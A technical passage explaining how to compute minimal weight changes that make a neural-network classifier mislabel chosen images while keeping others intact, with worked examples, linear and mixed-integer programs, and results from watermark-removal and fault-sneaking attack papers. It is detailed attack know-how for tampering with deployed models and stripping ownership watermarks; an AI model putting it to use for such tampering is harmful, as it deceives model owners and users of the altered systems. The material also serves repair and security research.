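The ℓ1 size is at least $|q_1| + |q_2| + |q_0|$, which is at least $q_0 - q_2$, so it cannot be below 1.5. Spreading the change over A and B doesn't lower this bound, because the sizes of the two parts add up to at least the size of their difference.

Linear-programming solvers return such multipliers along with the solution, so anyone can check the proof by hand or with a few lines of code. The multipliers also show how the bound depends on the safety margin $\gamma$. For general $\gamma$, the inequalities have $1 + \gamma$ and $1 - \gamma$ on the right, so the bound is $3(1 + \gamma) - 2(1 - \gamma) = 1 + 5\gamma$. Doubling $\gamma$ to 0.2 would raise the optimal value from 1.5 to 2. The sample $(1, 3)$ has a multiplier of zero, so the attacker could drop it without changing the answer.

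If the attack is untargeted, the preserved samples can change which wrong label requires the smallest weight change. Add a third class C to the example, with both weights zero and a bias of 0.5. For the chosen sample, $(2, 1)$, A's logit exceeds B's by 1 and C's by 1.5. Without preserved samples, switching the label to B requires a total weight change of 0.55, and switching it to C requires 0.8. With them, B requires 1.5, but C still requires only 0.8. Adding 0.8 to C's first weight gives C a logit of 2.1 for the chosen sample, where A has 2. The preserved samples keep their labels, since C has 2.9 against A's 3 for $(3, 2)$ and 1.3 against B's 3 for $(1, 3)$. An attacker who aimed for the second-highest logit would choose B and need almost twice the weight change, whereas the 0-1 variables let the solver select C.

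### When no change can work

Suppose the two-class example has a fourth sample, with features $(1, 0)$, which the network labels A with logits 1 and 0. The change of size 1.5 would change its label to B, because it raises B's logit for this sample to 1.3. If the attacker also wants to preserve this sample's label, no change to the output layer works, however large.

The reason is that $(2, 1)$ lies halfway between $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 2)$. Each logit is a linear function of the features plus a constant bias, so A's lead over B at the midpoint is the average of its leads at the two ends. If A leads by at least 0.1 at both ends, it also leads by at least 0.1 at the midpoint, but the attack requires B to lead there. The inequalities give the same result. The new sample requires $q_1 + q_0 \le 0.9$, and averaging this with the inequality for $(3, 2)$ gives $2q_1 + q_2 + q_0 \le 0.9$, but the chosen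 sample requires the same sum to be at least 1.1.

The same argument covers any number of samples and classes. Suppose feature vectors $f_1, \dots, f_n$ all have label $s$, and $h = \lambda_1 f_1 + \dots + \lambda_n f_n$ is a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Then for every rival class $j$,

$$z_s(h) - z_j(h) = \sum_i \lambda_i \big( z_s(f_i) - z_j(f_i) \big) \ge \gamma.$$

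So $h$ also has label $s$. Each class therefore occupies a convex region of feature space, so if two points belong to the class, every point on the line segment between them does too. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. An output-layer attack can't change the label of a chosen sample that lies in the convex hull of preserved samples with the same current label.

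The attack can still fail when the chosen sample lies outside that hull. A preserved A sample may sit between the chosen sample and a preserved B sample, and if both ends are labelled B, then so is the A sample between them. For two classes, the attack is possible exactly when the hull of all samples that should end up as A does not touch the hull of all samples that should end up as B. Some straight boundary then separates the hulls, and scaling up the weights gives any margin $\gamma$ the attacker wants. With three or more classes, the hulls must still be disjoint, but the boundaries must also be consistent with each other. In a plane, the three boundaries between three classes have to meet at one point unless they are parallel, because A also ties with C wherever A ties with B and B ties with C.

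If the attacker in the original three-sample example could not change the biases, the attack would fail even without $(1, 0)$. The sample $(3, 2)$ equals 1.4 times $(2, 1)$ plus 0.2 times $(1, 3)$. With zero biases, B's lead at $(3, 2)$ would be the same combination of its leads at the other two samples, so it would be positive whenever both of those leads are.

When a two-class attack with $d$ features has no solution, Kirchberger's theorem implies that some group of at most $d + 2$ samples has labels that cannot all be satisfied together. In the example, $d = 2$ and the samples $(1, 0)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(3, 2)$ form such a group. The solver's multipliers identify one of these groups, and the attacker can drop the constraint on one of its preserved samples. Alternatively, the attacker can penalize broken constraints instead of forbidding them, or change earlier layers, which moves the feature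 vectors.

Samples often lie between others in two dimensions, but much less often in high dimensions. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) considers points drawn uniformly at random from a high-dimensional ball. With probability close to 1, no point is a weighted average of the others, so a hyperplane can separate any one point from the rest. Almost all of the ball's volume is close to its surface. In $n$ dimensions, the chance that a random point lies within 5% of the radius from the surface is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is about 10% in two dimensions and 99.95% in 150.

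Real feature vectors are not uniform, since training pulls samples of the same class together. But *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found a similar pattern in a standard ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, whose last hidden layer has only 64 features. In that feature space, every test image lay outside the convex hull of the whole training set. This suggests that few chosen images would lie inside the convex hull of a thousand preserved ones. However, the paper tested unseen images, whereas this attack targets training images, and the result rules out only the simplest obstacle to the attack.

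### When any labels are possible

An attacker can sometimes give a set of samples any labels. Appending a 1 to each feature vector accounts for the bias, so $(2, 1)$ becomes $(2, 1, 1)$. If these extended vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, the attacker can choose every logit of every sample freely. With 150 features, the extended vectors have 151 entries, so this can hold for up to 151 samples.

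*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* gives the smallest ℓ2 change for this case. Let the columns of $H$ be the extended feature vectors, and let $\tilde{Y} - Y$ hold the desired changes to the logits, with one column per sample. The change to the weights and biases is

$$(\tilde{Y} - Y)\,H^{\dagger},$$

where $H^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse for matrices that aren't square. If the columns are dependent, an exact solution exists only when the desired logit changes obey the same relations as the feature vectors. For a sample midway between two others, for example, the logit change must be the average of the other two. Otherwise the formula gives only the best approximation. The change also has a simple structure, because its rank is at most the number of samples whose logits change.

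This formula keeps the preserved samples' logits unchanged, although the attacker only needs their labels to stay the same. In the three-sample example, the extended vectors $(2, 1, 1)$, $(3, 2, 1)$ and $(1, 3, 1)$ are independent. Raising B's logit for the chosen sample to 2.1 without changing any other logit requires changes of about −0.37 and −0.73 to B's weights and 2.57 to its bias. The ℓ1 size of these changes is 3.67, compared with 1.5 for the linear program, which preserves only the labels.

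A thousand preserved samples cannot be linearly independent in 151 dimensions. By Radon's theorem, any 152 points in 150 dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet, so at least one labelling of them is impossible. The attack may still succeed, because the attacker needs one specific labelling, which differs from the existing, possible one in only a few samples. But success is no longer guaranteed, so the attacker has to run the solver on each case to find out.

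Independence also doesn't limit the size of the change. Suppose the chosen sample is still $(2, 1)$ and the only preserved one is $(2, 1.01)$, also labelled A. The two extended vectors are independent, so a solution exists. But B must lead by at least 0.1 at the first point and trail by at least 0.1 at the second, and the points differ by only 0.01 in the second feature. B's lead must therefore fall by at least 0.2 over that distance, which requires a slope of −20 or steeper, where the original slope is +1. The smallest change lowers B's second weight by 21 and raises its first by 11.05, for an ℓ1 size of 32.05. Without the preserved sample, the smallest change would have an ℓ1 size of 0.55.

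This problem appears as a small singular value of $H$ in the formula for the ℓ2 change. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, and the pseudoinverse divides by them. Here the smallest is about 0.0065, so the pseudoinverse can multiply a desired logit change by about 155. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* notes that an attacker can avoid some of these large weight changes by accepting slightly different logits, but this doesn't help when the two nearby samples must end up with different labels.

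If an attacker picks a training image with a near-duplicate in the training set, the duplicate will therefore probably be misclassified too unless it is in the preserved set. Including it may require a weight change large enough to disturb the outputs for all other inputs. In the example, the change of 32.05 lowers B's logit for $(1, 3)$ from 3 to about −49.

### Finding the smallest change with a verifier

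Goldberger and colleagues derived the output-layer program from verification, which searches for an input to a fixed network. They kept the inputs fixed and searched for changes to the weights. If only one layer may change, the values entering that layer are constants for a given image, so they could build a new network whose inputs are the weight changes and whose outputs are the modified network's logits for that image. The verifier then determines whether any weight changes within a limit $r$ produce the desired label. For several images, they made one copy of the new network per image and gave all the copies the same weight changes. A binary search over $r$ finds the smallest limit that produces the desired labels, up to a small tolerance.

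The paper's example has two features and two classes. One input has features $(0, 2)$ and logits −2 and 2, and the aim is for the first class's logit to match the second's. The first feature is zero, so only the two weights that multiply the 2 matter, and these are −1 and 1. If each weight may change by at most 0.5, the logits can get no closer than −1 and 1, so the verifier returns no. With a limit of 2, it returns yes. The search ends at a limit of 1, where both weights become zero and the logits tie.

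When only the output layer changes, the new network contains no ReLUs, and a linear program finds the minimum ℓ∞ size in one step. For the ℓ1 size, Goldberger and colleagues write that the absolute values rule out a linear program, and they used a verifier that supports absolute values. The verifier was unnecessary, because a linear program can minimise a sum of absolute values using only the bounds $d_{jk}$ and $e_j$ used above. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* refers to such linear forms as standard.

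Their example also accepts a tie as a success, although a tie doesn't ensure that the label changes. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021), a follow-up on repair, requires a gap of 0.1 between the two logits, which has the same role as $\gamma$. In its example, the features are $(10, 1)$ and the logits are 11 and −11. The smallest output-layer change moves one weight from 1 to −1.21. The size of this change, 2.21, is the required shift in the margin, 22.1, divided by the largest feature, 10. Changing a second layer as well reduces the total change to 2.11.

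### Removing watermarks

The main experiment concerned watermarks, which network owners use to prove ownership. The owner trains the network on some unusual images with deliberately assigned labels and keeps the images secret. The owner can then identify a stolen copy because it reproduces those labels. To remove a watermark, a thief has to change the label the network gives to one of these training images, which is the same task as an untargeted weight attack on a chosen sample.

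Goldberger and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 150 ReLUs and ten outputs. It had 100 watermarks and an accuracy of 97%. They changed only the 1,500 output weights and accepted any new label. They removed each watermark separately, then sets of several at once. The accuracy figures come from attacks with no constraints on any other image. The table gives averages over the sets they tried.

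| Watermarks removed | Smallest ℓ∞ change | Accuracy afterwards | Smallest ℓ1 change | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 87% | 27.95 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 79% | 51.12 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 71% | 73.52 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 59% | 118.09 | 86% |
| 7 | 1.05 | 48% | – | – |
| 25 | 1.86 | 9% | – | – |
| 100 | 2.18 | 5% | – | – |

Removing all 100 watermarks was possible but left the network less accurate than random guessing, which would score about 10%. Goldberger and colleagues concluded that 100 watermarks were enough to protect this network.

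For every single watermark, the smallest change gave the image the label that originally had the second-highest logit. This must happen when there is one chosen sample and no preserved ones. The smallest ℓ1 change that closes a margin $m$ is $m$ divided by the largest feature, and the smallest ℓ∞ change is $m$ divided by twice the sum of the features. Neither divisor depends on the rival class, so the class with the smallest margin always needs the smallest change. With preserved samples, a different class may need the smallest change, as with class C in the worked example.

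The two formulas also explain why the damage differs. The ℓ1 solution puts the entire change on the weight that multiplies the largest feature. In the example Goldberger and colleagues illustrate, one weight out of 1,500 changed by about 35. An image's logits stay the same if that feature is zero but change greatly if it is large, so accuracy after removing one watermark ranged from 56% to 97%. The ℓ∞ solution changed almost every weight by a small amount, and accuracy always fell to between 86% and 88%.

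The hardest watermark to remove needed a 67% larger change than the easiest when measured by the ℓ1 norm, and a 26% larger change by the ℓ∞ norm. In one run using the ℓ1 norm, a change meant to remove five watermarks removed 80 of the 100, without much loss of accuracy. To flip only those five training images, an attacker would have had to list the other 95 as preserved samples.

The paper's linear program is for two classes, where each watermark has only one other possible label. With ten classes and several watermarks, allowing any other label requires 0-1 variables or many separate programs, and the paper doesn't explain how it handled this. If Goldberger and colleagues fixed the new labels in advance, the changes in the lower rows of the table may be larger than necessary. They stopped at five watermarks for the ℓ1 size because the computation became too slow. With new labels fixed in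 advance, the linear form of the ℓ1 objective would probably have allowed many more.

The loss of accuracy is not a fair estimate of the loss from an attack with preserved samples. Zhao and colleagues, who did penalise changes to other images, report losses of 0.8 percentage points on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, though with different networks and a different algorithm, ADMM. They also found that they could get only about ten images misclassified at once, and they attribute this limit to the networks. ADMM can't establish that, because its failure to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists. For changes to the output layer, solving a linear program would give either a working change or multipliers that prove there is none.

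### Beyond a fixed list of samples

Goldberger and colleagues also tried to repair a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Verification had shown that under certain conditions the network gave a stronger turning instruction than it should. These conditions cover infinitely many inputs, so the researchers could not write a constraint for each one. They started with one faulty input, computed the smallest output-layer change that corrected it, and used a verifier to search for another input that still produced too strong an instruction. They then added a constraint for each new input and computed the change again.

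The first two rounds changed one weight each and the third changed two, none by more than about 0.003. The researchers stopped the verifier after several days, while it was still checking the third version. The hard part was proving that no faulty inputs remained, and an attacker who wanted to corrupt a whole region of inputs would face the same problem.

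## Keeping the change small and the other predictions intact

The measure of size determines whether the solver changes a few parameters a lot or many parameters a little. The table applies three measures to the three-sample example from the output layer, with all three labels as constraints. Each row gives a smallest change under one measure and its size under the other two.

| Size minimised | Change to B's two weights and bias | Change to A's | Parameters changed | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
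|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0, −0.2, +1.3 | none | 2 | 1.5 | 1.32 | 1.3 |
| ℓ2 | +0.183, −0.283, +0.467 | the opposite | 6 | 1.87 | 0.81 | 0.467 |
| ℓ∞ | +0.275, −0.375, +0.375 | the opposite | 6 | 2.05 | 0.84 | 0.375 |

Once one parameter moves by 0.375, the others can move by up to 0.375 without increasing the ℓ∞ measure, so the solver spreads the change over all of them. Every unit of change adds the same amount to the ℓ1 measure, so minimizing it favors changing only the parameters that help most. A linear program also has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region, where the number of changed parameters is at most the number of label constraints that hold with equality. In the example, two constraints hold with equality and two parameters change.

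The ℓ2 size falls in between. Doubling a parameter's change quadruples its contribution to the squared size, which discourages large individual changes, but parameters with more influence still change more. Solvers minimise the squared size, which gives the same solution as minimising the size itself and turns the linear program into a quadratic program.

### Limiting the number of changed parameters

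An attacker who alters memory with a laser or row hammer has to work on each parameter separately. Zhao and colleagues point out that tuning the laser or finding the right bits can take a long time, so the number of changes matters more than their size. Dumont and colleagues also find ℓ0 attacks a good match for fault injection, but warn that an ℓ0 constraint generally makes the optimisation complex. They are discussing altered inputs, but the same is true of weights. An attacker who edits a model file has less reason to limit the number of changes, because changing a million parameters is as easy as changing one.

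To limit the number of changes to $k$, the attacker gives each parameter a 0-1 variable $u_j$, as in the opening branch-and-bound example:

$$-M u_j \le \delta_j \le M u_j, \qquad u_j \in \{0, 1\}, \qquad \sum_j u_j \le k.$$

The last constraint lets at most $k$ parameters change. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* uses the same pair of constraints to limit tampering with training samples. The attacker can also drop the limit and minimise $\sum_j u_j$.

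In the three-sample example, changing only one parameter cannot meet all the constraints, because any such change large enough to relabel the chosen sample also relabels $(3, 2)$. The ℓ1 solution changes two parameters, so two is the minimum.

Finding this minimum is much harder in a real network. The output layer with 150 features and ten classes has 1,510 parameters, and there are about $10^{25}$ ways to choose ten of them. How many the solver can rule out depends on $M$. When it relaxes the 0-1 variables, it can set each $u_j$ to $|\delta_j|/M$, so the limit on the count becomes

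$$\sum_j |\delta_j| \le kM,$$

which is just a limit on the ℓ1 size. In the example the smallest ℓ1 size is 1.5. With $M = 100$, the relaxation proves only that the attack needs at least 0.015 changed parameters, which rounds up to one. With $M = 1.3$, the bound is 1.15, which rounds up to two and settles the question without any branching. But the smaller constant also forbids any change above 1.3, so the proof covers only attacks within that limit.

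### Boxes around each weight

Since $M$ limits every change, a sensible value is the largest change the attacker would accept. Large changes are easy to spot. *NNSplitter* (2023), which protects a model by degrading its weights, criticises early fault injection attacks for making extremely large changes that a defender can remove by restricting the weights' range. *SBFA* (2025), an attack on stored bits, avoids this by keeping each altered weight between the smallest and largest original weights in its layer. This rule adds two linear inequalities per weight to a mixed-integer program.

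A box can also be proportional to each weight's own size:

$$-\rho\,|\theta_j| \le \delta_j \le \rho\,|\theta_j|.$$

The program stays linear because the attacker knows $\theta_j$. With $\rho = 0.1$, a weight of 2 can change by at most 0.2 and a weight of 0.01 by at most 0.001. A parameter that is zero cannot change. In the worked example both biases are zero, so a proportional box keeps them at zero and makes the attack impossible for any $\rho$.

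Restricting the attack to one layer, or to the biases, sets every other $\delta_j$ to zero. This makes the program smaller but leaves fewer ways to satisfy the constraints.

### Why a small change is not enough

Repair methods often minimise the change in the hope of protecting the rest of the network's behaviour. Refaeli and Katz give this as their reason for seeking a minimal modification. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, answer with a counterexample. Their network has two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and two classes, 0 and 1:

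$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 0.2x_1 + x_2 + 0.2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; 0.01x_1 + x_2 - 0.11),$$

$$z_0 = 0.5h_1 + h_2 - 0.2, \qquad z_1 = 2h_1 - h_2 - 1.$$

The input $(9, 0)$ belongs to class 0, but its logits are 0.8 and 3, so the network predicts class 1. The repair raises the weight of 0.01 in the second hidden unit. The paper mistakenly gives the new value as 0.02, which changes the logits to only 0.87 and 2.93, so the network still predicts class 1. The weight has to rise to about 0.135. No first-layer change with a noticeably smaller ℓ1 norm repairs this input.

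With the corrected number, the paper's conclusion holds. The network originally classified the input $(100, 20)$ correctly as class 1, with logits of 40.8 and 58.5. After the repair, the logits are 53.3 and 46.0, so the network predicts class 0. The weight rose by only 0.125, but it multiplies the first input, so the increase adds 12.5 to the hidden unit's value when that input is 100 and about 1.1 when it is 9. An attacker who wanted to relabel $(9, 0)$ would cause the same unintended error.

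A small change does protect some samples. Theorem 4.1 of *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* implies that a sample with margin $m$ keeps its label if

$$\|\delta\|_p < \frac{m}{2^{(p-1)/p}\, L},$$

where $p$ is 1, 2 or ∞ and $L$ limits how far the logits can move per unit of weight change. For an ℓ1 change to the output layer, $L$ is the sample's largest feature, or 1 if that is larger. In the three-sample example, $(3, 2)$ has a margin of 1 and is therefore safe from any change with an ℓ1 size below 1/3. But the smallest attack on the chosen sample alone has size 0.55, so the theorem does not protect $(3, 2)$. Inputs close to a decision boundary have margins close to zero, so no positive limit on the size of $\delta$ protects them all.

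### Three ways to protect other predictions

The attacker therefore has to include other samples in the program. The strictest way is to make their labels hard constraints, as in the programs above, but then the program may have no valid solution.

A label constraint also preserves a sample's label but can let its margin shrink. In the worked example, the ℓ1 solution reduces A's margin at $(3, 2)$ from 1 to 0.1, so a much smaller change to that sample's features would now cause an error. Yu and colleagues exploited this weakness when they removed networks' robustness to altered images. To prevent it, the attacker can require each preserved sample to keep, say, half its original margin. A stricter option is to limit how far a layer's outputs may move on the reference samples, as *VNN* (2023) does when it simplifies networks to make them easier to verify. Both requirements are linear when only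 the output layer changes.

If the hard constraints have no solution, the attacker can relax them with slack variables $\xi_i$ and penalise the slack:

$$\min \; \|\delta\|_1 + \lambda \sum_{i \in P} \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_{i p_i} - z_{ij} \ge \gamma - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0,$$

for every preserved sample $i$ and every class $j \ne p_i$. The chosen samples keep their hard constraints. A larger $\lambda$ makes it more expensive to violate a preserved sample's constraint.

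The penalty measures how far the constraints are violated, not how many samples lose their labels. Adding the sample $(1, 0)$ to the worked example makes the hard constraints impossible to satisfy. With $\lambda$ below 1, the solver adds 0.55 to B's first weight, and $(3, 2)$ is misclassified as B by a margin of 0.65. With $\lambda$ above 1, it adds 0.2 to that weight and 0.7 to B's bias. This change is larger, with size 0.9, and reduces the margin to 0.3, but $(3, 2)$ is still misclassified. The other preserved samples keep their labels in both cases, so the attacker gains nothing from the larger change.

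To limit the number of lost labels, the attacker can replace $\xi_i$ with $M_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is a 0-1 variable, and require $\sum_i v_i \le b$. If $b = 1$, the solver returns the change of size 0.55. The replacement adds one 0-1 variable for every preserved sample.

A third approach limits the average loss on a reference set, where the loss is the error measure used in training. Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, do this for repair. They minimise the squared ℓ2 change while requiring correct labels on a few adversarial images and no increase in training loss beyond some slack. These constraints are nonlinear because all the layers can change, so the method repeatedly solves quadratic programs that use linear approximations. This does not guarantee an optimal or even a valid solution.

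In one test, Zhao and Kronqvist corrected the predictions of an MNIST network with 162,710 parameters on 50 adversarial images. Accuracy under a strong gradient attack rose from 4.0% to 65.9%, while ordinary test accuracy fell only from 98.55% to 98.46%. The training loss rose from 0.020 to 0.029, which shows that loss and labels are only loosely connected. Zhao and Kronqvist also write that the size of the parameter change is not directly related to the network's performance, and that they minimise it mainly to focus the search.

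In a weight attack, a limit on the average loss can miss individual errors. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an image whose correct label gets a probability of 1% contributes about 4.6. Three such images among MNIST's 60,000 raise the average by only 0.00023. The limit therefore allows the three errors the attacker wants, but also three unwanted ones.

### The fault sneaking attack

The 2019 fault sneaking attack uses penalties to protect other predictions. Zhao and colleagues start with $R$ images, choose $S$ of them to misclassify and preserve the remaining $R - S$. They minimise

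$$D(\delta) + \sum_{i=1}^{R} c_i \max\Big( \max_{j \ne l_i} z_j(x_i; \theta + \delta) - z_{l_i}(x_i; \theta + \delta),\; 0 \Big),$$

where $l_i$ is the wrong target label for a chosen image and the correct label for a preserved one. $D$ is either the ℓ0 or the ℓ2 size, and the constants $c_i$ set the weight of each image's penalty. A penalty is zero once the intended label has the highest logit, even if it only ties with another.

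They solve this with the splitting method ADMM, not an integer solver. The algorithm keeps two copies of the change, $\delta$ for the labels and $v$ for the size, and a vector $s$ that accumulates the difference between them. Each round has three steps:

1. Choose the $v$ that minimises $D(v) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|v - (\delta - s)\|^2$, where the constant $\rho$ sets how strongly the algorithm pulls the copies together.
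2. Update $\delta$ with a gradient step that lowers the label penalties and keeps $\delta$ close to $v + s$.
3. Add $v - \delta$ to $s$.

Only the first step depends on the measure of size. In the ℓ0 version, keeping a nonzero entry $a$ of $\delta - s$ adds 1 to the step's objective and setting it to zero adds $\rho a^2/2$, so the algorithm zeroes every entry with $a^2 \le 2/\rho$. The ℓ2 version shrinks every entry by the same factor, so it produces zeros only when the vector is so short that the algorithm sets all of it to zero.

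Zhao and colleagues attacked two networks, each with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. The MNIST network had a test accuracy of 99.5% and the CIFAR-10 network 79.5%. They first compared layers on MNIST, using the ℓ0 version of the attack with no preserved images. The table gives the number of parameters changed.

| Layer changed | Parameters in layer | 1 chosen image | 4 chosen images | 16 chosen images |
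|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fully connected | 205,000 | 14,016 | 40,649 | 120,597 |
| Second fully connected | 40,200 | 5,390 | 14,086 | 34,069 |
| Output | 2,010 | 222 | 682 | 1,755 |

The output layer needed the fewest changes, so the remaining experiments used it. But these counts are far above the true minimum. With one chosen image and no preserved ones, the single bias attack always works, so the minimum is one parameter, not 222. ADMM succeeded by changing two biases when only the biases could change.

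With several images, if any output-layer change satisfies all $n$ linear inequalities, then one that alters at most $n$ parameters does too. Eight chosen images with ten classes give 72 inequalities. Zhao and colleagues report 100% success on eight images when changing only the output weights, but ADMM altered 1,644 weights when 72 or fewer would have been enough. Those fewer changes might have been larger, however, and could have done more damage to other images.

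The next experiment compared the two versions of the attack on the MNIST network's output layer.

| Chosen images | Preserved images | Parameters changed, ℓ0 version | ℓ2 size, ℓ0 version | Parameters changed, ℓ2 version | ℓ2 size, ℓ2 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1,026 | 863 | 1,431 | 393 |
| 5 | 5 | 1,208 | 804 | 1,432 | 344 |
| 5 | 15 | 1,606 | 498 | 1,964 | 226 |

Each version did better on its own measure, but all the changes were very large. In the first row, an ℓ2 size of 863 spread over 1,026 parameters means a typical change of about 27 per parameter, while trained output weights are usually well below 1. A box constraint that kept the weights within their original range would probably rule out such changes.

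The main experiment measured accuracy on all 10,000 test images after the attack. Each row gives the total number of images in the objective, including the chosen ones.

| Network | Images in total | 1 chosen | 2 chosen | 4 chosen | 8 chosen | 16 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (99.5% before) | 50 | 85.2% | 73.1% | 64.7% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| | 100 | 96.9% | 86.6% | 81.3% | 76.1% | 65.2% |
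| | 200 | 96.7% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| | 500 | 98.6% | 98.5% | 97.8% | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| | 1,000 | 98.7% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (79.5% before) | 50 | 57.7% | 52.9% | 44.9% | 26.2% | 18.3% |
| | 100 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 55.8% | 42.5% | 31.5% |
| | 200 | 72.3% | 67.6% | 69.6% | 57.2% | 35.4% |
| | 500 | 78.5% | 77.4% | 76.2% | 74.5% | 73.2% |
| | 1,000 | 78.5% | 78.2% | 77.5% | 77.9% | 76.4% |

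The number of preserved images affected test errors more than the number of chosen ones. With 49 preserved images, misclassifying a single MNIST image caused about 1,430 additional test errors. With 999, it caused about 80. The test images were not in the objective, so preserving some images also protected many that the attacker had not listed.

There was no clear threshold at which accuracy began to fall. With 1,000 images in total, attacking up to four chosen images lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on MNIST and 2.0 on CIFAR-10. Attacking eight lowered it by 2.7 and 1.6 points, respectively. The last column understates the loss of accuracy from sixteen errors, because typically only about ten of the sixteen attempts succeeded.

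For one, two or four chosen images on MNIST, the number of changed parameters tended to fall as the total number of images, chosen and preserved, rose from 200 to 1,000. Zhao and colleagues explain that preserving more labels keeps the altered network closer to the original, so it needs fewer changes. But if the labels are hard constraints, preserving more images can't lower the minimum number of changed parameters, because any change that satisfies the larger set of images also satisfies the smaller one. Either ADMM missed solutions for 200 images that changed fewer parameters, or its solutions for 1,000 broke some of the preserved labels.

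### What later attacks changed

Later attacks limit the change more strictly. Bai and colleagues count flipped bits instead of changed parameters, which more closely reflects the physical work of altering memory. *SBFA* also limits each weight's range.

Other work does not use a list of preserved samples. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023), the attacker edits only the last linear layer of a face recognition network. The attacker has samples of the targeted people but no ordinary images, and does not know who will be in the deployed system's database. The paper describes its method, "weight surgery", as affecting only the chosen people. Without preserved samples, that selectivity has to come from how the method constructs the edit, whereas a mixed-integer program can enforce it only for the samples it lists.

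*NNSplitter* points out that attacks on the last layer also do not survive fine-tuning, in which the owner trains the network further. Constraints on the labels do not prevent this, because they apply only to the weights at the time of the attack.

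## Changing hidden layers

An attack on the output layer can fail because changing the output weights does not move the feature vectors. For example, if a chosen sample's feature vector lies between those of preserved samples of its own class, no output weights can separate it from them. Changing a hidden layer moves the feature vectors and can remove this obstacle. When Majd and colleagues repaired networks, their program sometimes had no solution if only the last layer could change, but it always had one when they changed a hidden layer. However, changing a hidden layer can switch ReLUs on or off, so even a targeted attack needs 0-1 variables.

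### The program for one hidden layer

Suppose the attacker changes only hidden layer $l$. Nothing before that layer changes, so one run of the original network gives the values $h_i^{(l-1)}$ that enter it for each sample $i$, and these are constants. With $\delta_W$ and $\delta_b$ for the changes to the layer's weights and biases, the values entering its ReLUs are

$$v_i^{(l)} = (W^{(l)} + \delta_W)\,h_i^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)} + \delta_b,$$

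which is linear in the unknowns. The outputs of these ReLUs are unknown too, but the next layer multiplies them by weights that stay the same, so its values are also linear in the unknowns. This continues up to the logits:

$$v_i^{(k)} = W^{(k)} h_i^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)} \quad \text{for } k = l+1, \dots, K-1,$$

$$h_i^{(k)} = \max\big(0, v_i^{(k)}\big) \quad \text{for } k = l, \dots, K-1, \qquad z_i = W^{(K)} h_i^{(K-1)} + b^{(K)}.$$

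The attacker replaces each maximum with the four big-M inequalities from the input attack, adds the usual label constraints and minimises the size of $\delta_W$ and $\delta_b$. The resulting MILP is exact, so apart from rounding, its solutions are precisely the changes to layer $l$ that satisfy the label constraints within the chosen limits.

The program needs one 0-1 variable for each sample and each ReLU from the changed layer onward. If layer $k$ has $n_k$ ReLUs and there are $N$ samples, the total is

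$$N\,(n_l + n_{l+1} + \dots + n_{K-1}).$$

With 100 samples and two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, changing the first layer requires $100 \times (50 + 50) = 10{,}000$ of these variables, and changing the second requires 5,000. The count grows with each preserved sample but doesn't depend on the number of weights in the changed layer.

As in an input attack, a ReLU needs no 0-1 variable if bounds show that it is stable, meaning always on or always off. Suppose the value entering a ReLU in layer $l$ is −5 for some sample and the previous layer's outputs add up to 20. If no weight or bias in the layer may change by more than 0.1, the value can move by at most $0.1 \times (20 + 1) = 2.1$, so the ReLU stays off. Interval arithmetic extends the bounds to later layers, but the bounds get looser with each layer.

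### A one-neuron example

A network has one input $x$ and one hidden neuron, $h = \max(0, x - 1)$. The logit of class A is always 1.5, and the logit of class B is $h$. The network labels both $x = 0.5$ and $x = 2$ as A, since B's logits are 0 and 1. The attacker wants to add $\delta$ to the neuron's weight and $\beta$ to its bias so that the network labels $x = 0.5$ as B and still labels $x = 2$ as A, each with a logit margin of at least 0.1. The changed neuron must then output at least 1.6 at $x = 0.5$ and at most 1.4 at $x = 2$.

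At $x = 0.5$ the value entering the neuron is −0.5, so the neuron is off. Slightly changing its weight or bias leaves its output at zero, so the gradient of B's logit with respect to each is zero. A gradient method that starts from the original parameters gets no information from the chosen sample about which way to move.

The solver doesn't need a gradient, because it considers both states of the neuron. If the neuron stays off at $x = 0.5$, B's logit is 0 and the attack fails. If it is on, the two label constraints become

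$$0.5\delta + \beta \ge 2.1, \qquad 2\delta + \beta \le 0.4.$$

Subtracting the first constraint from the second gives $1.5\delta \le -1.7$, so $\delta$ can be at most −1.133. The first constraint then requires $\beta$ to be at least 2.667. Both parameters can take these values at once, so they give the smallest change under all four measures of size.

| Input | Required label | B's logit, original | B's logit, bias +2.1 | B's logit, weight −1.133 and bias +2.667 |
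|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 3.1 (wrong) | 1.4 |

Raising the bias by 2.1 would be enough to misclassify the chosen sample, but it would also move the preserved sample to B. The solver instead changes the weight from 1 to −0.133, so the neuron's output falls as $x$ rises.

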